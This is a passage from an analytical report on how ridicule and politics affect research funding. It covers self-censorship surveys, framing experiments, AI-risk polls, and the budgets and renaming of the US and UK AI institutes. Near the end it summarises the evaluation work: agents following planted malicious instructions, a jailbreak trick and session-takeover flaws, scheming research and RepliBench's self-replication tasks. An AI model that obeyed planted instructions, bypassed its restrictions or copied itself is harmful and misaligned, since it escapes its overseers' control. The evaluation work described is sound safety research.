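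The House had voted against cancelling the grants, and the topics that researchers avoided included condom use and childhood sexual abuse, which are hard to dismiss as frivolous. The rewording also made it harder for Congress to see what it was paying for. These facts count against the view, which someone who agreed with Toomey might hold, that all this was proper oversight because Congress pays for the research and is entitled to influence its priorities.

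### How much the answers can show

The 80 researchers who did not reply could change the results a lot. About 42 respondents removed words, so the share among all 162 researchers could be anywhere from 26%, if none of the nonrespondents did, to 75%, if all of them did. The share who dropped studies could be anywhere from 9% to 58%. Kempner thinks the bias could go in either direction, because three people refused to take part for fear that someone would subpoena the data, while eight were openly enthusiastic about the study.

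The researchers who replied were describing their own behaviour two or three years after the controversy. Kempner counted a change as self-censorship only if the researcher blamed the controversy for it, but people can be wrong about their own motives. A researcher whose next proposal failed might blame politics for a decision that had more to do with the reviewers.

Some of the 17% might have dropped a study anyway. Kempner did not survey a comparison group of untargeted researchers, and says the study cannot demonstrate cause and effect. Even that comparison would have been imperfect, because researchers outside the list may also have been frightened. The survey also excluded students and junior scientists who had not yet won their own grants, and who may have had the most freedom to choose another subject.

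Even a complete survey could not isolate the effect of ridicule, because the researchers had faced jokes, moral disapproval, a nearly successful vote and a call from their funder within a few months. The government was also restricting work with sex workers abroad at the time. The study is therefore better evidence that a political attack can change research without cutting its funding than that ridicule alone can.

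Grant databases cannot easily show how many researchers abandoned a subject, because some kept studying it but reworded their grants. Suppose that 100 researchers have grants that mention sex workers. Twenty then abandon the subject, and half of the other 80 delete the words. A keyword search would find 40 grants, making it look as though 60 researchers had stopped, three times the true number.

The same problem affects more recent counts. Government Executive (2026) reports that the number of NSF grants mentioning "climate change" fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025, partly because NSF approved fewer such grants and partly because researchers described their work differently. Diversity terms in the summaries of new NIH grants became 25% less frequent between January 2024 and June 2025, according to BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024*.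 Lapid (2025), in *Language in health research grants is changing under political pressure*, observes that researchers may be considering diversity less or may just be less willing to mention it in writing.

### Surveys after the cancellations of 2025

Ithaka S+R surveyed American academics between 22 September and 17 November 2025, the year in which NIH and NSF stopped thousands of grants. It emailed the survey to 225,663 addresses and reports a response rate of 2.98%, though the 4,003 complete and partial responses it analysed come to less than 2% of the addresses. People with strong feelings about politics may have been more likely to answer, and with so few replies there is no way to rule out a large bias.

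Respondents ticked whichever statements applied to them. Overall, 20% ticked the statement that they had avoided certain research topics in the past five years "due to changes in state law or policy". In the 21 states that restrict teaching on subjects such as race and gender, 29% did. The question was about state laws, so these figures don't measure reactions to the federal cancellations.

The questions about federal policy mostly concerned money and jobs. In 2025, 8% of respondents had a federal grant cancelled, 24% saw a programme cancelled that they had applied to or considered applying to, and 40% had less research money available at their institution. Another 4% had moved abroad or applied for an academic job there because of restrictions on their research. None of the published questions covered whether respondents had reworded a proposal or whether a politician had mocked their work.

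SciOPS, a panel of academic scientists run from Arizona State University, conducted a smaller survey that is closer to Kempner's. It asked 280 scientists at 131 universities whether they had censored themselves since January 2025 because they feared harm to their work or career. Almost half had reframed research topics and more than a third had abandoned plans for at least one, according to The Conversation's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*.

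| Survey | Respondents | Changed wording | Dropped or avoided topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempner | 82 researchers whom critics had targeted | 51% | 17% |
| Ithaka S+R | 4,003 academics | Not in the published questions | 20%, because of state laws |
| SciOPS | 280 academic scientists | 55% | Over a third |

The similarity between 51% and 55% is probably a coincidence. Kempner's respondents had all appeared on a list of suspect grants but kept their funding, whereas the SciOPS panel was a general sample surveyed during mass cancellations. The Conversation also describes the 55% as having "reviewed or adjusted" key words, which could include people who checked a proposal and left it unchanged.

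Some of the recent rewording was also compulsory. The NIH said in guidance that researchers should replace terms such as "health equity" with measurable concepts, according to NOTUS's *NIH Pauses New Funding for Grants That Include ‘Health Equity,’ ‘Structural Racism’*. Researchers who change a word because their funder requires it are not censoring themselves as Kempner's respondents did.

### What to ask AI safety researchers

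None of these results necessarily applies to research on AI risk. The closest group in the Ithaka S+R survey is computer scientists, and only 73 took part. They were about as likely as social scientists to have avoided topics because of state laws, but the sample is so small that their true odds could plausibly be anywhere from two-thirds to more than twice those of social scientists.

A survey of AI safety researchers modelled on Kempner's would need to ask at least the following:

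- Have you removed a term such as "superintelligence" or "extinction" from a proposal for public money, and did the planned experiments change as well?
- Which topics have you dropped, or decided not to propose?
- Was the main reason mockery, political hostility to AI regulation, a funder's advice, doubts about the science, or new AI models that made the work obsolete?
- Did you consider applying for public money and then decide against it?

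The question about reasons matters more here than it did for Kempner because AI researchers often have to change their plans anyway. Job changes would be weak evidence, since AI companies hire many of these researchers for reasons unrelated to ridicule. The survey would need a comparison group, perhaps researchers who test AI systems for faults that don't attract ridicule. To reliably detect a difference in dropped studies as large as 17% versus 7%, it would need about 165 people in each group, which may be more than the publicly funded part of the field has.

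Ideally, the survey would start before any political attack, so that researchers would not have to rely on memory. The survey team could then follow the same people's proposals over several years and compare the methods to see whether the projects had changed or only their titles. But this would require a record of who had given which answers, and some researchers would probably refuse to take part for fear of a subpoena, as three did in Kempner's study.

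## Experiments and polls on ridicule and wording

Researchers who reword a grant summary assume that politicians and the public react to the words as well as to the research. Experimenters could test this by giving people different descriptions of the same study and asking whether it deserves public money, but very few have. There is more evidence on how to describe the risks of AI, but most of it concerns whether people worry or would sign a petition rather than whether they would be willing to pay for research.

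### The Wastebook experiment

The closest thing to a test of mockery used the Wastebook, a satirical list of federal spending that Senator Coburn published every year from 2009 to 2014. Tong, Vultee and colleagues (2019), in *A Source of a Different Color*, chose six projects from it, three in social science and three in fields such as biology. For each project they had the Wastebook entry, a university press release and the researchers' own summary from NSF's website. Each of the 170 American participants read about three different projects, one in each style, and rated them from 1 to 7. The average ratings were:

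| | Wastebook entry | Press release | NSF summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth federal funding | 3.16 | 3.91 | 3.85 |
| Useful | 3.66 | 4.53 | 4.37 |

The Wastebook entries scored about 0.7 points lower on funding, a moderate difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. When asked for the main point of a Wastebook entry, 31 of the 170 readers (18%) answered that the project wasted money. The other two styles together drew only 11 such answers. Republicans gave 33 of the 42 answers.

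This experiment does not isolate the effect of mockery, because in a Wastebook entry a politician also complains about the cost and tells readers what to think. Either of these, or the fact that the source is a politician, could lower support. No group read only a bare description, so part of the gap may also come from universities and researchers making their projects sound good. However, even the press releases scored below the midpoint of 4 on funding.

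A better experiment would give all participants the same facts about a study, including its cost. Half of them would also read a joke, and half of each group would read an explanation of the study's purpose. The experiment would need about 800 people to reliably detect an effect of the joke half as large as the Wastebook's, and about four times as many to test whether the explanation cancels that effect.

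Some evidence suggests that information helps against complaints about cost. Science News' *Most Americans like science* describes an experiment that Jillian Goldfarb and Douglas Kriner ran in a 2014 national survey. People who learned how little of the federal budget goes to science became more willing to increase science funding. American Scientist's *Why Are We Funding This?* urges researchers to respond to claims that their work is silly by explaining the value of publicly funded research. That advice is sensible, but Goldfarb and Kriner tested the effect of a budget fact, so their experiment doesn't show whether such explanations work against ridicule.

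Some people are probably more receptive to mockery than others. Hubner, Della and Hart (2025), in *To Fund or Not to Fund?*, found that anti-elite views of science predicted opposition to research funding better than conservatism did. Jokes about professors wasting taxpayers' money seem likely to appeal to people with such views. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Five Factors That Assess Well-Being of Science Predict Support*, people who think scientists are prudent and their work beneficial are more likely to want more funding. Both findings are correlations, so they cannot show that politicians would change support for funding by changing these perceptions.

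An effect found for one topic may not apply to another. Laenen (2026) reviewed more than 160 studies of how wording affects opinions on social policy in *Framing social policy preferences*. The effects depended on the message, the audience, the speaker and the circumstances, and few researchers had studied how these combine.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of research on long-term AI risk often argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. This is a substantive objection rather than ridicule. If it were correct, legislators would have a good reason to fund something else, and researchers would have a good reason to choose other words.

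Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives have that effect in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All the participants were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Some people read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in style.

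The headlines about extinction made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on opinions about present harms were less consistent:

| Opinion about present harms | Change in earlier experiment | Change in third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
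| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Their impact would be significant (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

After correction for the large number of tests, only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result here that supports the critics, narrowly missed the usual threshold (adjusted p = 0.051). The same fall did not appear in the third experiment, which is stronger evidence because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. Extinction headlines probably do not make readers care less about present harms, at least in the time it takes to complete a survey.

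However, participants in these experiments could worry about both kinds of harm without having to divide a fixed budget between them, as a funding committee must. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas and funding. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction argument largely unsupported in the wider debate, because attention to immediate concerns has not fallen and has sometimes grown. That attention might have grown faster, though, without the talk of extinction.

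### Which descriptions of AI risk move people

Campaigners have mostly asked which messages would get people to act. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. In October 2025 they showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

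This method produces a ranking, so one theme has to come last even if people find all six persuasive. With only three messages per theme, one unpopular sentence can lower a theme's rank. This happened to mental health, because people disliked a line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality.

A British trial gave a similar result for extinction. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act on different harms after reading about them. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) gives the scores as 100 for environmental damage, 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. The scores are presumably relative to the highest, which was set at 100, so the 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Waging Nonviolence's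 *The data center fight is going global* (2026), apparently describing the same trial, reports that willingness to act was more closely linked to anger than to fear.

Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab's funding proposal, shows that the group wanted to help campaigners recruit people. Trippenbach and colleagues also favour mobilising the public. These aims explain why both tests measured willingness to act. They are no reason to distrust the low scores for extinction, since many AI safety campaigners would have preferred the opposite result. But research funding rarely depends on petitions, and a message can fail to get people to protest without being easy to ridicule. Inequality, for example, also ranked low in the American test, though people don't find it a funny subject.

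Warnings about AI catastrophe may also be more persuasive when they describe a particular victim. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study of stories about AI risk in which the most compelling was a fictional one about an identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. A researcher could use such a story to explain the danger of AI-designed weapons, but a story that sounds like a film plot may be easier to mock.

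The evidence on security wording is mixed. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59%, for testing the most capable models for national security, to 78%. But the questions described different policies, so the word "security" may not have caused the lower figure. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Security wording might therefore work better with a Republican committee than with the public as a whole.

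None of these studies tested "reliability", perhaps the most obvious modest label for research on AI risk. They do suggest that a programme to test AI systems can gain support without convincing people that AI might kill everyone. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that focus group participants backed six government measures, including federal tests of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Focus groups are good for finding out how people react to a phrase but are too small to show how many voters agree.

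### The popularity of watching asteroids

Work on a remote risk can have wide public support even when people associate the risk with films. Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi* reports a 2023 Pew survey in which 60% of Americans called monitoring asteroids a top priority for NASA, and another 30% called it a lower priority that NASA should still pursue. It ranked first on the list, with 64% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans calling it a top priority. Sending astronauts to the Moon and Mars ranked last.

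Public support for having NASA watch for asteroids makes it harder to explain why extinction messages about AI do badly. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons, none of which their ranking exercise tested: people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to dangers outside their experience. The first and third would seem to apply to asteroids too, since an impact also involves mass death and almost nobody has experienced one. People may find asteroids easier to take seriously because impacts have happened before and astronomers can point to the objects. Or the difference may come from the question, because it is easier to tell a pollster that NASA should act than to act yourself.

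When pollsters ask similarly undemanding questions about AI, they also find large majorities in favour. In 2023 AI researchers and company leaders signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement in July 2023. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports another survey, in which 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, mentioned by 36% of opponents, was that other problems mattered more. Those opponents objected to the priority given to AI risk, which researchers can at least argue about.

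More recent polls focus on regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 78% of voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found substantial demand for government action on AI and jobs. They also found that AI is not yet a strongly polarising issue, so a politician who mocks AI risk research cannot count on automatic support from half the country.

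None of these polls included a question about whether the government should spend more on AI safety research, or what it should cut to pay for it. Support for regulation is a poor proxy for support for funding, because voters may expect companies to bear the cost of regulation, whereas taxpayers pay for research grants. A useful poll question would include a sum and an alternative use for the money, as Coburn did when he proposed cancer research.

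### Why a majority may not protect a budget

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that most voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction did not consider it a top issue. Of 3,008 registered voters polled around the start of June 2026, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high, only about 2%, or roughly 60 people in the sample, held both views.

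A legislator who cuts a research programme has little to fear from a majority that will not base its votes on the subject. Trippenbach and colleagues cite political scientists who think that elites and institutions mostly decide issues that the public ranks low. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also cites a well-known study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions, which found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy. The average across those questions may hide cases where voters did pay attention, but a small research programme is unlikely to be one of them.

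According to NSEA's *Americans want scientific research government cut it anyway*, an article on a teachers' union website, the Trump administration disrupted $29.86 billion in research grants in 2025, although Americans in both parties strongly supported the country's scientific leadership. People can want their country to lead in science and still approve of cutting particular grants, so the disruption did not necessarily go against voters' wishes.

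Even NASA's new asteroid telescope, a popular project with support in both parties, did not get all the money it needed. Popular Science reports that it required $170 million for 2023, but NASA requested only $40 million and Congress provided $90 million. Most of the asteroid programme's earlier growth also had explanations other than public demand, such as NASA's plans for astronauts.

A single legislator can do a lot of damage when nobody else cares much, as Coburn did in 2013 with his restriction on political science. Public opinion could matter more if the danger from AI became visible. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, compares AI to abortion, where voters punished Republicans only after the Supreme Court had overturned Roe v. Wade. But researchers who rely on this would be waiting for something to go wrong.

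### Modest names and plain ones

A university team studying whether AI models hide dangerous abilities from their testers could call the same experiments "Detecting deception by superintelligent AI" or "Improving the reliability of AI capability tests".

One argument for the modest title is that it is more accurate. The team will work on today's models, and it can improve the tests whether or not superintelligence arrives. The word "superintelligence" also reminds people of films that the team doesn't want to discuss. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that familiar stories about killer robots help people imagine catastrophic risks but make a serious debate look like a blockbuster. A title that avoids these associations gives politicians less to quote and may win over a reviewer who cares about faulty software but thinks talk of extinction is nonsense.

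The first argument for plain description is that funders' definition of AI safety affects which projects they support. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) compares two definitions. If AI safety means preventing any harm from AI, funders will rank projects by how much harm of any kind they prevent. If it means preventing future catastrophes, they will rank the same projects differently and consult other experts. A reliability programme might therefore prefer a study of errors in hospital software to one of hidden abilities, and would be right by its own criteria. The team studying hidden abilities could then win its next grant by switching to hospital software.

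Earlier cases give this some support. Political scientists expected to change the substance of some projects to fit NSF's renamed programmes, and some NIH researchers abandoned studies as well as removing words. The American and British AI institutes have both removed "safety" from their names, which raises the same concern about whole organisations. But *What Is AI Safety?* warns that a name emphasising catastrophe would exclude experts on present harms and let companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

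Another argument for plain wording is that disguises can fail. SETI's opponents kept talking about Martians after NASA renamed the programme. A politician who discovers that a "reliability" grant was really about superintelligence can accuse the researchers of dishonesty as well as silliness, and the accusation would be partly fair. Such a grant programme would also have few defenders, because hardly anyone would have heard the real reason for it. *Big bang, low bar* argues against setting aside catastrophic risk in favour of immediate risks. That argument is harder to win if researchers never mention catastrophic risk in public.

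Supporters of strategic wording reply that people can start with a harm they recognise and learn about larger ones later. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* makes this case with the example of Britain's Online Safety Act, which grew out of concern about children and social media and now covers much more. Laws can broaden in this way, but none of the message experiments followed people long enough to see whether worry about jobs or children turns into support for research on catastrophic risk.

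A modest title seems defensible if the summary still states plainly why the team wants to do the work. Reviewers can then judge the real project, and the team has less reason to let the research move away from that purpose. The project could still be mocked, because a politician's staff can search summaries as easily as titles, as Senator Cruz's staff did in 2024. But the evidence that one plain sentence would make a project lose its funding is weaker than the evidence that researchers who change how they describe their work sometimes change the work itself.

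## AI risk research: who has mocked it and what happened to its public money

People were mocking research on long-term AI risk years before any government founded an institute to study it, when there was almost no public funding to cut. In November 2023, the United States and Britain each set up an AI safety institute. Both governments dropped "safety" from the names in 2025, while senior American officials were belittling the subject. The two institutes are therefore the best available test of whether ridicule has reduced public funding for AI risk research.

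### Killer robots and overpopulation on Mars

The best-known joke about the field comes from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu. In March 2015 he said that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He accepted that either problem might arise one day but saw no way to work on it productively yet.

In late 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, held a public vote for its annual Luddite Award, a mock prize for holding back technology. In January 2016 it announced that the winners were "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said that neither man was really a Luddite, but he complained that science-fiction scenarios frighten politicians and the public, who may then support less AI research of any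 kind. ITIF had also held a debate on superintelligent computers in June 2015 with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who takes the risk seriously.

The award resembled the Golden Fleece in form, but it went to famous people who were speaking for themselves, and no grant was at stake. Ng had no say over public money either, but the officials who dismissed AI risk in 2025 had some.

At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead, as Tim Hwang recounts in the newsletter ChinaTalk. In August David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. Two months later he accused the AI company Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that would hurt its competitors.

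"Hand-wringing" and "doomer" are ridicule, because they make a worry sound foolish without saying what is wrong with it. Sacks accused Anthropic of bad faith, which is a claim that could be true or false. Vance also gave reasons in the same speech, arguing that heavy regulation could kill a new industry and that governments should be suspicious when a large company asks for safety rules. None of these remarks singled out a publicly funded study, as Senator Coburn did with political science.

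By then, even some sympathetic observers found the field's public rituals faintly comic. Hwang called the Paris summit a "memorial service for the safety era" and thought AI safety increasingly resembled pantomime. He complained that its supporters kept repeating the same letters and demonstrations after these had stopped persuading anyone.

### What the critics argue

Ng's argument about timing was stronger in 2015, when researchers had no capable AI agents to experiment on. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell replied that developing AI is like moving everyone to Mars, a project already under way, and that developers should work out what people will breathe before they arrive.

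Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, similarly wrote in 2024 that researchers needed at least the beginnings of a design for something smarter than a house cat before they worried about controlling machines smarter than people. Progress since then has made the comparison with a cat outdated, but doubt about whether today's methods will work on stronger models is still a fair reason to prefer some proposals to others.

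Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raised a different objection in a 2024 essay on the probability of extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a physicist can sometimes calculate a risk from a well-tested theory, but neither method works for extinction caused by AI. Forecasts of it are therefore personal judgements expressed as numbers, and Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on them. This is a strong objection to an expensive or restrictive policy but a weaker one to a small research budget, because one reason to pay for research is that nobody knows how large a risk is.

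Some of the sharpest criticism of the field's methods has come from a public institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes and read human intentions into ambiguous behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults, and a lack of control conditions, in some AI studies. They wanted better experiments and did not suggest abandoning the subject.

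Other critics say that the money would do more good if it were spent on addressing harms that AI already causes, or that every delay to AI also delays new medicines. None of these objections is ridicule, because they would all apply equally to a study with a dull title. If a committee cut a programme because of them, supporters could reasonably complain that the committee had judged badly, but not that it had cut the programme because of ridicule.

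Experts disagree widely about the risk. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, the median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, depending on how the question was worded. A politician can therefore easily find a distinguished scientist who thinks the danger is exaggerated, but about 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority.

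### The American institute's budget

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST after President Biden issued an executive order on AI. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for fiscal 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, and the institute's future was unclear for some months. Its staff did not go with Vice President Vance to the AI summit in Paris.

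In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

CAISI's funding then stayed roughly the same. The statement accompanying the 2026 spending law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, allocated at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and up to $10 million to CAISI. Before adjusting for inflation, that was the same ceiling Congress had set for the AI Safety Institute two years earlier. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, Congress rejected the administration's proposal to cut NIST's research and standards work by $150 million.

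The words "up to" set a maximum but no minimum, so NIST could legally spend much less than $10 million on CAISI.

The proposals for later years are all higher:

| Proposal or law | Amount for the institute |
|---|---|
| Appropriation, fiscal 2024 | Up to $10 million |
| Appropriation, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| President's request, fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| House committee's spending bill, fiscal 2027 | Up to $15 million |
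| Senate committee's spending bill, fiscal 2027 | No separate figure in the published summary |
| House authorization bill, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year |
| Amendment to the authorization bill, withdrawn | $100 million a year |

The President's request is the most surprising of these because officials in the same administration had mocked "doomers". The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a hearing briefing, breaks down the increase. About $11 million would pay for evaluating American and foreign AI systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. Another $5 million would go to publishing evaluations of the most advanced models and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". The request would also add 34 positions for AI work at NIST.

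The administration proposed this increase for CAISI while asking Congress to cut NIST as a whole by 53.8%. Two-thirds of that reduction comes from dropping one-off projects that Congress had added for 2026. Without those projects, the cut to NIST's own work is about 28%. CAISI also fared better than quantum technology and biotechnology, which are not widely mocked and would lose $28 million and $19 million respectively in the same part of the budget.

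The increase is good evidence that a reputation for science fiction did not doom CAISI in the budget process, but weaker evidence that the White House wants research on long-term AI risk. Its stated aims include speeding up innovation and helping American AI dominate foreign markets. Testing a Chinese model for security flaws serves those aims, but studying how to correct a machine far more capable than its operators may not.

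### The bills of 2026

The House Appropriations Committee (2026) chose a lower figure in its report on the 2027 spending bill, up to $15 million. That is 50% more than CAISI's ceiling for 2026, in a bill that cuts NIST's funding by 30%. Part of the $15 million would have to pay for a grant programme on securing AI chips and verifying their location. Within 180 days, NIST would also have to write a voluntary security framework for AI used by federal agencies and publish guidance on the risks of models that anyone can download. These new tasks might leave little of the extra money for new tests of advanced models.

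The House appropriations committee put the guidance on downloadable models under the heading "Open Source AI Safety". The Commerce Department had removed the word "safety" from the institute's name a year earlier, but the committee evidently saw no need to avoid it.

In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year for six years and rename the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the same initials.

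The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because, he said, nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but feared it would endanger the bill's later progress. Nothing in Roll Call's account suggests that fear of ridicule played a part. The dispute that day was over whether NIST should study how data centres' energy and water use affects nearby communities. One Democrat said the majority had threatened to withdraw a bill if she offered an amendment on the subject.

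The bill still needed the approval of the full House and the Senate, and there are competing and related proposals. Another bill, S. 3952, also has a section on CAISI. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, describes a draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that would put existing AI programmes into law and block state AI laws for three years. Combining the two could bring CAISI more support, or involve it in a fight unrelated to its work. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove an earlier proposed block on state AI laws from a budget bill.

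In November, Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans published their bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which gives NIST $1.1 billion and mentions AI as one of several fields to support. The House committee's total is $1.3 billion, but about $275 million of that is for individual research projects, so the gap between the two chambers on NIST's regular work may be smaller than it looks.

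CAISI's budget for 2027 is not yet settled. A temporary law funds the government until 11 December 2026, and the two chambers of Congress are still negotiating, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. If they extend the temporary law instead of agreeing on new bills, CAISI will probably have to wait for any increase, a loss to the programme that ridicule would not have caused.

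Public funding for AI risk research is very small compared with what the government plans to spend on using AI. In July the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed research, as Scientific American reported, although it expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027. Even the $27 million the President requested for CAISI is about half of 1% of that pledge.

### Britain pays more

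Britain's institute began in April 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million and became the AI Safety Institute that November. It has since put its budget at around £66 million (roughly $88 million) a year. This is almost nine times CAISI's funding ceiling, though Britain's economy is much smaller than that of the United States.

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The government said the new name better described the institute's existing work, and did not present the change as a retreat from advanced AI.

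Five months later AISI launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on how to make AI systems follow their developers' intentions and remain under human control. It started with £15 million from the British government and several partners, and offered grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026 more partners had joined, including OpenAI and Microsoft, and the fund had grown to £27 million. AISI announced grants for 60 projects in eight countries. Some of the money came from companies and charities, so public funding was less than these totals.

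The Alignment Project is closer to long-term AI risk research than most of CAISI's work is. Nobody seems to have mocked it on the scale of Proxmire or Coburn, though a British politician could easily ridicule it as public spending on imaginary machines. The programme has grown.

Another British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme, which originally aimed to have AI systems produce mathematical proofs that their actions are safe. The subject is just as speculative, but the proposals are so technical that few outsiders could mock them.

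### Did ridicule change the names?

In the United States, ridicule could have been a cause of the institute's renaming, since Vance mocked safety in February 2025 and Lutnick removed the word from the institute's name in June. But the new administration had already revoked Biden's order on AI, and the change of party would have been reason enough to rename an institute created under Biden.

Lutnick gave ideological reasons, objecting to censorship and regulation, and did not call the institute's work silly. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the tasks it set for the institute's outside partners, and had added an instruction to reduce "ideological bias". Fairness is not a science-fiction concern, so its removal fits the administration's wider campaign against diversity programmes much better than it fits embarrassment about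 science fiction.

The British case supports the same conclusion. Kyle's government had not mocked AI risk, yet it removed the same word from its institute's name four months before the Americans did. It explicitly gave up work on bias, a harm that AI already causes, and kept the research on dangerous capabilities that people associate with films. If embarrassment about "doomers" had been the main motive, the government would more likely have done the reverse. However, Kyle announced the change three days after Vance's speech, and may have wanted to please an American government that disliked the word. In that case, American ridicule could have had some influence on the British decision.

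Hwang offers a broader explanation, that supporters of AI safety had relied on technical experts and international cooperation just as nationalism and great-power rivalry were making both less influential. He considers these changes structural and thinks much the same would have happened if Kamala Harris had won the 2024 election. Nobody can check that claim directly, but his argument explains why two governments of different parties chose new names that fit a focus on national security or competitiveness.

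The American instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks" is the best evidence that ridicule had some influence. It favours dangers that officials can point to over ones that might appear in later systems, and jokes about Mars would push an agency in roughly the same direction. But a serious critic such as Narayanan or Kapoor might give the same instruction for methodological reasons, and we cannot tell from the wording alone which concern lay behind it.

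### What went on under the new names

CAISI continued to test models, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around a model's restrictions, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI also found two security flaws in an OpenAI agent that together could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them.

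These useful results concern faults in existing products. Work on AI systems that might escape human control has a less certain place at CAISI. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did call for research on "interpretability", which tries to explain what happens inside a model, and "control", which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it may be untrustworthy. The plan gave the leading role to the Pentagon's DARPA, with CAISI and NSF as partners.

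AISI has kept more of the original subject. Two months after changing its name, it published RepliBench, which tests whether an AI model could copy itself to other computers and keep itself running. RepliBench splits the problem into ordinary tasks, such as renting a server or obtaining a copy of the model's own files. The best models could already do many of these tasks, but not all the steps needed to replicate on their own. Self-replicating AI sounds like science fiction, so an institute that had changed its name to escape ridicule would have been unlikely to publish this so soon.

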